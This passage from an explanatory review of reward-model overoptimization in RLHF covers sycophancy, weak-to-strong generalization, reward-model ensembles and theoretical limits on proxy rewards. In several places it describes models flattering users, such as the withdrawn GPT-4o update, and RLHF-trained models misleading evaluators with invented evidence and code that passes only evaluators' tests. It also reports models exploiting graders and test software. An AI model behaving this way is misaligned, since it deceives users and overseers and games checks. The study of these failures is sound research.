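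A preference for length isn't always a mistake. Lambert argues that style has value, and that models trained on preferences often present the same facts in a form that is easier to read. We can't tell from votes alone how much of the preference is error and how much reflects values the voters would still defend after checking the answers.

The best-known failure in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because it endorsed almost anything. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the updated model called this "incredibly powerful."

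According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The update did well on benchmarks, and users who tried it in a comparison test preferred it. Expert testers said that it "felt off," but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release.

The problem was probably not too few ratings. The comparison test collected even more user judgments, and they supported the update. The warning came from testers who judged the model differently. The users may even have been right about what they liked, since a thumbs-up records whether a reply pleased someone at that moment, not whether it was good for them. But this explanation comes from the company, after the event. A published experiment that repeated the training without the user ratings would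 be much stronger evidence.

Users may also find this failure hard to notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure human approval and correctness separately. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

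They trained 7B models with PPO against three rewards. Two were reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of answers and arguments like those in the reading task. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

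People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
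| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs became harder to read and passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

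These results explain why fresh labels may not fix this kind of error. Suppose every wrong answer fooled the same share of evaluators, and five evaluators voted on each answer. With the Arena reward model, the majority would have approved 44% of wrong answers before training and 84% afterwards. Adding more votes would have lowered the first figure and raised the second. Optimization can turn scattered mistakes into shared ones by finding answers that fool most people.

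The evaluators had only three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read it carefully. Their error rate was already above 40% before training. More time might have changed the outcome considerably. The models were also small by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show whether stronger ones would mislead people more or answer correctly more often.

### Changing what the labels measure

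Some of developers' responses to shared mistakes involve collecting more data, but these help mainly by changing what a label records.

Expert labelers help if they notice things that other labelers miss, as the testers of GPT-4o did. The labeling procedure can matter as much as who does the labeling. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiment, the same annotators produced much more useful labels when they had to check facts and run code. But careful judgment isn't complete protection. In the reading experiment, the task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from evaluators who had no time limit, and optimizing against it still made wrong answers more persuasive. It's unclear whether the evaluators judged badly or the reward model failed to reproduce their judgments. Even with better labelers, adding more of the same kind reduces only random mistakes.

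In AI-assisted critique, a second model shows labelers possible flaws in a response before they judge it. If 70% of people approve a wrong answer and a critique lowers this to 40%, the majority verdict becomes correct and additional labels begin to help. Wen et al. and Sharma et al. both recommend this kind of assistance. However, Wen et al. note that most studies of it don't test subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. A critic trained on the same labelers' judgments may also miss the errors they miss.

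Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading programs with a classifier based on a model's internal activity. The classifier identified flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

A developer can read and correct a rubric, which is much harder to do with labelers' tastes. But a bad criterion affects every label, so a rubric can also introduce a shared mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric included an instruction for the judge to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

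They then trained a 3B model against each rubric, and separately against a rubric that favored the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second kind. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end. The effect is modest, and they had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

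Developers could also rebalance the preference data so that it contains more cases where users are wrong. This needs no new preference labels, but somebody has to determine which claims are wrong. An easier variation is to change the instructions to the reward model. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation they gave to the Claude 2 reward model. Selecting responses with the new scores reduced sycophancy more than selecting with the original ones. So the reward model could already detect some of the sycophancy it had been rewarding.

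Checkable rewards replace human approval with a test of the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The programming task shows especially clearly why more data would not fix the original reward. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all, but the original training reward used just the two simplest. Grading the same programs with all the tests changes what the reward measures, while grading a million more with the two simplest would still reward programs that pass only those two.

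A check can also be incomplete or open to manipulation. Lambert reports that models trained on checkable tasks now sometimes exploit the graders and test software instead of solving the problem. Many things people want from a chatbot, such as good advice about a quarrel, have no test that a developer could run, so the reward still depends on somebody's judgment.

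## Do larger reward models and ensembles correct the labelers' errors or learn them?

Larger reward models and ensembles tend to correct labelers' errors that look random and learn those that follow a simple pattern. In the main experiment on this question, large models trained on a small model's imperfect labels almost always became more accurate than the small model, but in reward modeling they usually gained only about a tenth of what correct labels would have added. Ensembles of reward models nearly eliminated overoptimization when a gold model supplied the labels and the only errors were random. With human labels, they reduced overoptimization but did not prevent several undesirable behaviors.

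### Two opposite predictions

Suppose labelers want accurate answers but often mistake confident wrong answers for accurate ones. A large reward model trained on their choices might learn to prefer the accurate answer and treat the mistakes as noise, because pretraining has already taught it a lot about accuracy and this rule explains most of the labels. Or it might learn to prefer the accurate answer unless the other one sounds more confident, which predicts the labels better. Training favors the second rule in the long run, since its objective is to predict labels.

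A simplified calculation shows what decides between them. Suppose the labels contradict the intended rule on 10% of pairs, while a more complicated rule predicts every label. Call this the labelers' rule. An ideal learner starts out believing that the labelers' rule is $e^C$ times less likely than the intended rule with 10% random mistakes. The intended rule gives each label an average log-probability of $0.9\log 0.9 + 0.1\log 0.1 = -0.325$, and the labelers' rule gives it zero. Each label therefore shifts the odds toward the labelers' rule by 0.325 nats on average, and the learner changes its mind after about

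$$n = \frac{C}{0.325} \text{ labels}.$$

This takes 31 labels when $C = 10$, about 3,100 when $C = 1{,}000$, and about 308,000 when $C = 100{,}000$. If the mistakes are random, no rule predicts them on new pairs, and more labels only strengthen the evidence for the intended rule.

$C$ is small when the errors follow a simple pattern, such as a preference for length, and large when pretraining strongly favors the intended rule over the labelers' rule. A larger model could raise or lower $C$, because it can better predict both what is accurate and what people find convincing. Extra random noise only delays the change. If labelers also flip 20% of their choices at random, each label shifts the log-odds by 0.073 nats, and the change takes about 4.5 times as many labels.

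How regular the errors are, how familiar the intended rule is, and how long training continues also matter in the experiments, although real networks don't calculate odds like this.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the two predictions at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The experimenters trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured the student's success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

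$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 65%, and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 25%. A student that copies every error has a PGR of zero.

On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but they recovered almost none with the smallest supervisors. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

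The reward-modeling test treats human preferences as correct, so the errors in it are a small model's wrong predictions of what people chose. It measures whether a large reward model can avoid repeating the errors of a flawed supervisor, but it can't detect mistakes in the human labels themselves.

Better training methods helped much more on the language tasks than on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modeling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the responses, without preference labels, which raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the PGR reached between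 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required correct labels.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. More labels from the same supervisor wouldn't cure this, even though it looks like overfitting. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate them perfectly and end with a PGR of zero.

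More encouragingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy the errors and the experimenters had trained them to do so. This supports the first prediction, that a larger model treats errors as noise. The result may not carry over to human errors, because the strong models had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing but never on a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be much easier for future models to imitate, so their results could be too optimistic.

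### Regular errors and random ones

Burns and colleagues also created artificial errors to see which ones a student would copy. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly and was only slightly more accurate. When they instead flipped labels at random until the labels were no more accurate than the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

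They then added random flips to a supervisor's regular errors. The student reached about the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the regular ones.

The language tasks gave similar results. When all the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the wrong labels were random, students often kept improving throughout training. Adding random noise to a real supervisor's labels made students copy the supervisor less closely, especially early on, but they didn't end up more accurate. This roughly matches the simplified calculation, in which noise delays the learning of regular errors but doesn't prevent it.

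The most extreme test made the supervisor's errors trivial to copy by adding its verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even the method that reinforces confident predictions fell from about 80% to 4.6%.

Sycophancy partly resembles this test. Users often state an opinion in their prompts, and if labelers favor answers that agree with it, the opinion helps predict the label. It is a less reliable clue than the added sentence, which always predicted the label correctly, because labelers do not always choose the agreeable answer. Still, the resemblance suggests that a preference for agreement is among the easier labeler errors for a reward model to learn, whatever its size.

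### Explanations and limits from later work

Later papers have mostly tried to explain why a student can beat its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines the role of complementary knowledge, meaning that the student and supervisor know different things, so training can combine what both know. It studies 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, using a setup that matches an earlier reproduction by Scherlis and colleagues. In Moniri and Hassani's theoretical model, from *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student learns easy features of the task from the supervisor and gets the hard ones from its own pretraining.

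If this is right, reward modeling may have had poor results because pretraining teaches less about which of two chatbot replies people prefer than about whether a scientific statement is true. The gain from training on the text of the responses fits this explanation, since that training made the task more familiar without adding any labels. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the tasks as an open question.

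*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies which of a weak supervisor's errors survive in a strong student. In its theory, the damaging errors are those that the student's main features can express but the supervisor's main features do not cover. It reports that the overlap between what the student's features express and what the supervisor's miss strongly predicts how well students do. Better features are therefore not enough, because some of them may also represent the supervisor's mistakes well.

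Other work is more critical. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on weak labels is not consistent, meaning that the estimate need not approach the truth as the data grow. Mixing in data from another source doesn't generally help if that source is biased too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training the strong model for too long. These theorems cover simplified settings, but they agree with the fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed within a single pass through the data.

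*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the same design to reward models that output a score and tests them under a shift in preferences. As its title indicates, a student that outperforms its supervisor on comparisons like those in its training data may lose that advantage on others. This matters for overoptimization because optimizing a policy always moves its outputs away from the training data. Burns and colleagues measured only accuracy and didn't optimize a policy against any of their students.

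### Sycophancy and model size

Larger language models are more sycophantic in some tests. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Perez and colleagues generated test questions automatically and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) ran three of the same tests, which cover politics, philosophy and research on language processing, on Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8B to the 62B model and by a further 10.0% from the 62B to the 540B model. Training the models to follow instructions increased it again.

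These results suggest that larger pretrained models are better at working out what a user wants to hear. If so, a reward model built from one would need fewer labels to learn that labelers reward agreement, which corresponds to a smaller $C$ in the calculation above. But the results are about models that answer questions, so they don't show that larger reward models score flattery more highly.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Every model deferred to claims in the prompt before fine-tuning. Dropping an answer when the user objected was largely absent before fine-tuning but present in every model afterward. Deference to a claim in the prompt is therefore available as a feature before reward-model training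 begins.

The evidence from reward models and judges is more favorable to larger models. OpenAI's larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger rubric checker made far fewer errors than the weaker one, though of the same kinds. We would expect this if size removes many mistakes without changing which patterns mislead models.

Another approach is to restrict what the reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward from a rubric of named behaviors and uses preference labels only to set each behavior's weight. The labels came from a Gemma model following a constitution written for Claude. Although that constitution discourages sycophancy, the fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight.

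A developer can read this weight and change it, or require in advance that it not be positive. Restricting the model to the rubric also makes it harder for the model to learn biases that the rubric doesn't describe. In the flattery example, a small network avoided the labelers' bias only because it happened to be unable to represent flattery. With a rubric, the developer chooses what the model can represent, but has to think of the relevant behaviors first.

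### What averaging can reveal

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose each model's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in the average of $k$ models is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five models leaves 60% of the original variance, and averaging any number of models leaves at least 50%, because averaging doesn't remove the error the models share.

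This makes ensembles useful for diagnosing where errors come from, but the diagnosis depends on how the models differ. Models trained on the same preference labels can share errors caused by chance patterns in those labels. More labels would remove these sampling errors, but averaging the models does not.

| What differs between the models | Errors that averaging can reduce | Errors that averaging keeps |
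|---|---|---|
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Chance effects of fine-tuning | Chance effects of pretraining, chance patterns in the labels, labelers' shared errors |
| Random seed in pretraining | Chance effects of pretraining and fine-tuning | Chance patterns in the labels, labelers' shared errors |
| Sample of labels | Chance patterns in the labels | Labelers' shared errors, effects of a common pretrained model |

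Bai and colleagues' test with two halves of their data resembles the case in the last row, and it revealed sampling error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that the two models had the same pretraining data, which limits how much they can differ. The test may therefore have understated the problem.

### Ensembles with a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models trained on the same comparisons, differing only in their fine-tuning seed. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The last two methods are conservative because they penalize a response when the models disagree about it. The table uses invented scores and a penalty of half the variance.

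| Response | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Answer that one model misjudges | 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 0 | −4.7 |
| Answer that all five misjudge | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One model's error is large enough to make the mean pick the second answer over the good one. The conservative methods avoid this, but all three methods pick the answer that every model scores too highly.

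In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples and correct labels, all three ensemble methods raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. When a random 25% of the labels were wrong, they raised it by 70% to 75%. With the wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but the conservative methods did not.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The conservative methods alone only reduced the decline, but adding a small KL penalty prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially lowered the gold score. Ensembles helped with proxy reward models from 7M to 1.3B parameters, and their benefits added to those of larger reward models and more data.

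Disagreement among the five models is also a warning sign. When Coste and colleagues optimized the mean score with correct labels, the variance between the models almost tripled during training. With wrong labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times, but it grew about 20% when they penalized it. The policy was moving toward responses on which the models' errors differed, and these are the errors an ensemble can detect.

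Ensembles that need less compute may work about as well. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three separate scoring layers to one 1.3B network and reached a gold score similar to that of three complete reward models, as measured by a 6.7B gold model.

### Ensembles with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of gold labels for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and helping chatbot users. The third was writing summaries factually consistent with a news article. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220M to 3B parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

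On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At 3B parameters, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But at every size, two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. They also gave much lower scores to each other's picks than to their own, and this gap did not disappear in the larger models.

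Ensembles of five models helped, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. The table shows how often the best-of-n summary beat one from the starting policy at the 3B size, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Reward model | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

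The second kind of ensemble removes about a third of the single model's losses, and the first kind removes about a seventh. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score declined most often with single models. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, it declined only when the members had 220M parameters.

That judge was trained on the same labels as the ensembles, so it probably shares some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2 as a judge, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data. Its ratings also favored ensembles over single models, but they showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the first judge's ratings had.

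They then looked for bad habits directly and found five that ensembling did not prevent:

- Chatbot answers increasingly took the form of lists. The share rose to about 50% with the ensemble, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out more numbers.

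Labelers' shared errors only partly explain these habits. People did slightly prefer longer Reddit summaries and summaries with more copying, and optimization greatly exaggerated both preferences. But lists were equally common among the responses people preferred and those they rejected, so the labels show no overall preference for lists. The reward models probably came to favor lists by extrapolating beyond the data in a similar way. Only three of the five ensemble members, when used alone, produced policies with lists in about half their answers, but the habit persisted when the members were averaged.

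Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can push a policy into a region where every model in the ensemble is wrong in the same direction. The models' shared errors therefore come from gaps in the training data as well as from labelers' mistakes.

### How much is overfitting?

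Neither ensemble experiment measures what share of overoptimization is overfitting in the strict sense, meaning sampling error. The errors an ensemble removes are unlikely to be the labelers' shared mistakes, because all the members were trained on the same labels. Some may still come from coverage gaps, since reward models with different seeds can score unfamiliar responses differently. The errors that remain can include sampling error from the common data set. A cleaner test would train several reward models on separate samples of human labels, optimize policies against their average, and repeat this with larger samples. Larger samples should reduce the bad habits caused by sampling error but not those caused by labelers' preferences.

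Coste and colleagues showed that nearly all the decline in best-of-n can disappear when the labels contain no systematic mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for human labels, and they describe their conclusions as more negative for that reason. But the two experiments also differ in their tasks, models and judges, so the difference between their results doesn't measure labelers' bias.

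Sampling error's share of the total error depends on the amount of data, so even an accurate percentage from one setup would not apply to another. Suppose that with 10,000 labels, sampling error has a variance of 4 and shared error has a variance of 1, so sampling error is 80% of the total. If its variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels, a million labels would reduce it to about 0.04, or 4% of the total. A small experiment can therefore make overoptimization look mostly like overfitting, while a developer with far more labels of the same kind faces mostly shared errors.

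Optimization pressure changes the percentage too. Ensembles gave clear improvements with best-of-n sampling, but Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64 samples, which gives a KL divergence of only about 3 nats. The five bad habits appeared in reinforcement learning, which moved the policies much farther from the responses that people had labeled.

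## Can the proxy improve as fast as the optimization against it strengthens?

The proxy can keep up in some settings, but nothing ensures that it will. More labels and larger reward models let developers optimize harder before quality falls. But developers also train for longer and use more capable policies, so the outcome depends on whether the proxy improves as fast as the optimization strengthens. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether larger policies exploit a reward model sooner. In theory, much depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors, and on which responses. Developers can instead limit the optimization, but they then give up some of the gain.

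The proxy can easily fall behind. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, increasing the KL divergence by ten nats requires about 22,000 times as many comparisons.

### Do larger policies exploit a reward model sooner?

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same 12M reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. A repeat with a 3B reward model gave similar results.

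The larger policy also had a lower KL divergence from its starting policy after the same number of training steps. Gao and colleagues suggest that this kind of training works like Bayesian updating from the starting policy, and that extra size only improves the starting point. If so, a developer could use a larger policy without needing a better reward model. But they tested only two policy sizes and warn that other trends may exist.

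Raychev and colleagues found a different pattern when they used 4B judges to train story-writing policies of four sizes. With the judge that reasons before its verdict, gold ratings peaked near the end of about 460 steps for the 0.6B and 1.7B policies, around step 320 for the 4B policy, and around step 130 for the 8B policy. The 8B policy had the highest peak, but the judge that was adequate for the two smallest policies throughout training failed it less than a third of the way through.

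The type of judge mattered, as did the size of the policy. With a 4B judge that gives its verdict directly, the 8B policy kept improving until step 450 and peaked 302 Elo points higher than with the reasoning judge, the widest such gap in the study.

These results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who measured optimization pressure by KL divergence instead of training steps. If the 8B policy changed more in each step, it could have peaked early in training but at a similar KL divergence. But in the 2022 experiment, the larger policy changed less per step. Raychev and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

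In a third comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues trained 7B, 14B and 32B policies on medical questions, using the same weak checker to grade each policy against a rubric. The reference panel gave the larger policies higher scores. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the checker newly credited, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three policies, so in this experiment the larger policies were neither safer nor much quicker to exploit the checker.

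### Sudden drops in true reward

An earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), gave more reason to worry about capable policies. The researchers built four reinforcement learning environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' model size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively at a capability threshold, and true reward dropped sharply.

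A sudden drop is especially dangerous because developers can't predict it from the results of weaker agents. A developer who improved the reward model to keep pace with a smooth trend would be unprepared for it.

Later work has found something like a threshold in language models, but not a general law. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures both reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) and a model's ability to predict what the evaluator will accept. In one environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed this ability. The hacking score was 0.48 at 7B and 0.65 at 14B.

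The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from hacking rates in different models, because the models usually differ in training, architecture and prompting as well as size, and the tasks differ too.

### Why rare, enormous errors matter

A normal distribution has a light tail, so values far from the average are extremely unlikely. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

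A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The true value is normal. In one case the error is normal too. In the other, its density is

$$\frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)^2},$$

which has the same variance but a heavy tail. The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.71 in both cases. The table gives the average true value of the responses with the highest proxy scores.

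| Responses selected | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.05 |

The heavy-tailed proxy is slightly better than the one with normal errors under mild selection, but almost all of its gain disappears under strong selection. A response needs a score of about 60 to be among the top one in a million under the heavy-tailed proxy. True values practically never exceed 6, so nearly all of that score must be error. With normal errors, the cutoff is only about 6.7, and a response that passes it most likely has both a high true value and a large error.

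El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this into a warning about correlation. They consider a goal with an upper limit and an error whose tail follows a power law. If the correlation between measure and goal is $\rho$, they advise against selecting a smaller fraction than about

$$\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}.$$

With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the corresponding rule for a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about one in 50 billion.

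Both rules are rough, and the first depends on the goal having a limit. In another example, the goal also had a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error's. Harm began only when selecting around the top one in four million, whereas the rule would have given one in 256. If the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger.

### The tails of real reward models

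*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested how heavy-tailed the scores of real reward models are. It scored tens of thousands of random or model-written sequences with two open reward models, of 1.4B and 7B parameters. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high scores found no enormous ones. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible text.

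*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, optimizing harder keeps raising true value, without limit if true value is unbounded. Yet Gao and colleagues saw true value clearly decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors are not independent of true value, because responses with large errors also tend to be bad. It adds that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

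The paper gives an example in which dependence between error and true value is enough to eliminate the gain. True value is normal with variance 1. Responses with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all other responses have no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores almost all belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Under extreme selection, the average true value returns to zero.

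El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited. In their construction, the proxy's error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst, so stronger selection favors ever worse outcomes. Measuring the error's mean and variance would not reveal this danger, even if they were measured separately for good and bad responses.

### Does more data thin the tail?

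More data can reduce the typical error without changing the shape of the tail. Suppose ten times as many labels shrink every error in the table's heavy-tailed case by the same factor, cutting the error variance to a tenth. The correlation between proxy and true value rises from 0.71 to 0.95. Average true value still declines as selection gets stronger, though the decline starts later. The top one in a million responses by proxy score have an average true value of only 0.16, compared with 0.05 before.

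The tail would thin if new labels corrected the largest errors first. Labels on the optimized policy's outputs are more likely to do this than ordinary labels.

Current reward models can do much worse on some exploits than they do on average. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, from 0.6B to 20B parameters, on pairs of a good response and one altered to exploit the reward model. On average, the models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but several did worse than chance on particular kinds of alteration. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one 3B model preferred the good response only 21% of the time and one 8B model 40%. The 20B model did worse than several smaller models on most kinds of alteration.

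The eight models differ in their training data and methods as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of data. The test also counts how often the models are wrong instead of how large their errors are. An experiment that tracked the largest errors as the number of labels grew would be much more informative.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an optimizer at the limit of capability. The designer specifies a proxy reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment fully and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

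In Marklund and colleagues' model, an agent that acts at random is harmless because it leaves the world roughly as it was. An extremely capable agent with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, and the result is almost always much worse for the designer. They call performance catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the values of these two outcomes to the designer.

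Their main theorem concerns how much information the proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, q\big).$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome, and $q$ is the expected true reward from optimizing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The KL divergence is between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $q$.

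With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If the agent could bring about no single outcome with probability above one in a billion, the proxy would need at least 2.3 billion bits. Comparing two responses that were chosen without reference to the designer's preferences provides at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose only one outcome in a billion is reachable. The agent picks the reachable outcome with the highest proxy score, and that outcome could be anywhere in the space. The proxy therefore has to identify safe outcomes throughout the space, even though its information about unreachable regions is wasted.

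The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about another, however similar. This is a very strong assumption, and reward models are useful only because it is false. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, reward models improved the choice of responses to prompts that were not in their training data.

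Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes within a group have the same reward and different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but $p$ is now the probability of reaching any outcome in a group. If an agent could reach a typical group with probability 0.1 instead of one in a billion, the requirement in the example would fall from 2.3 billion bits to 23.

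They argue that generalization is unlikely to help this much. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that outcomes in the same group are either all reachable or all unreachable, which makes a group as hard to reach as a single outcome. That seems reasonable for narrow groups of nearly identical outcomes. But a broad group such as "the power grid keeps working" contains many different outcomes, and a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them. How people's values divide outcomes into groups is an empirical question outside the theorem's scope.

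The bound also counts information from every source. Pretraining text contains a lot of information about what people value, so preference labels wouldn't need to supply it all. A network with billions of parameters can store 2.3 billion bits. But Marklund and colleagues expect a realistic coding agent to need far more. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

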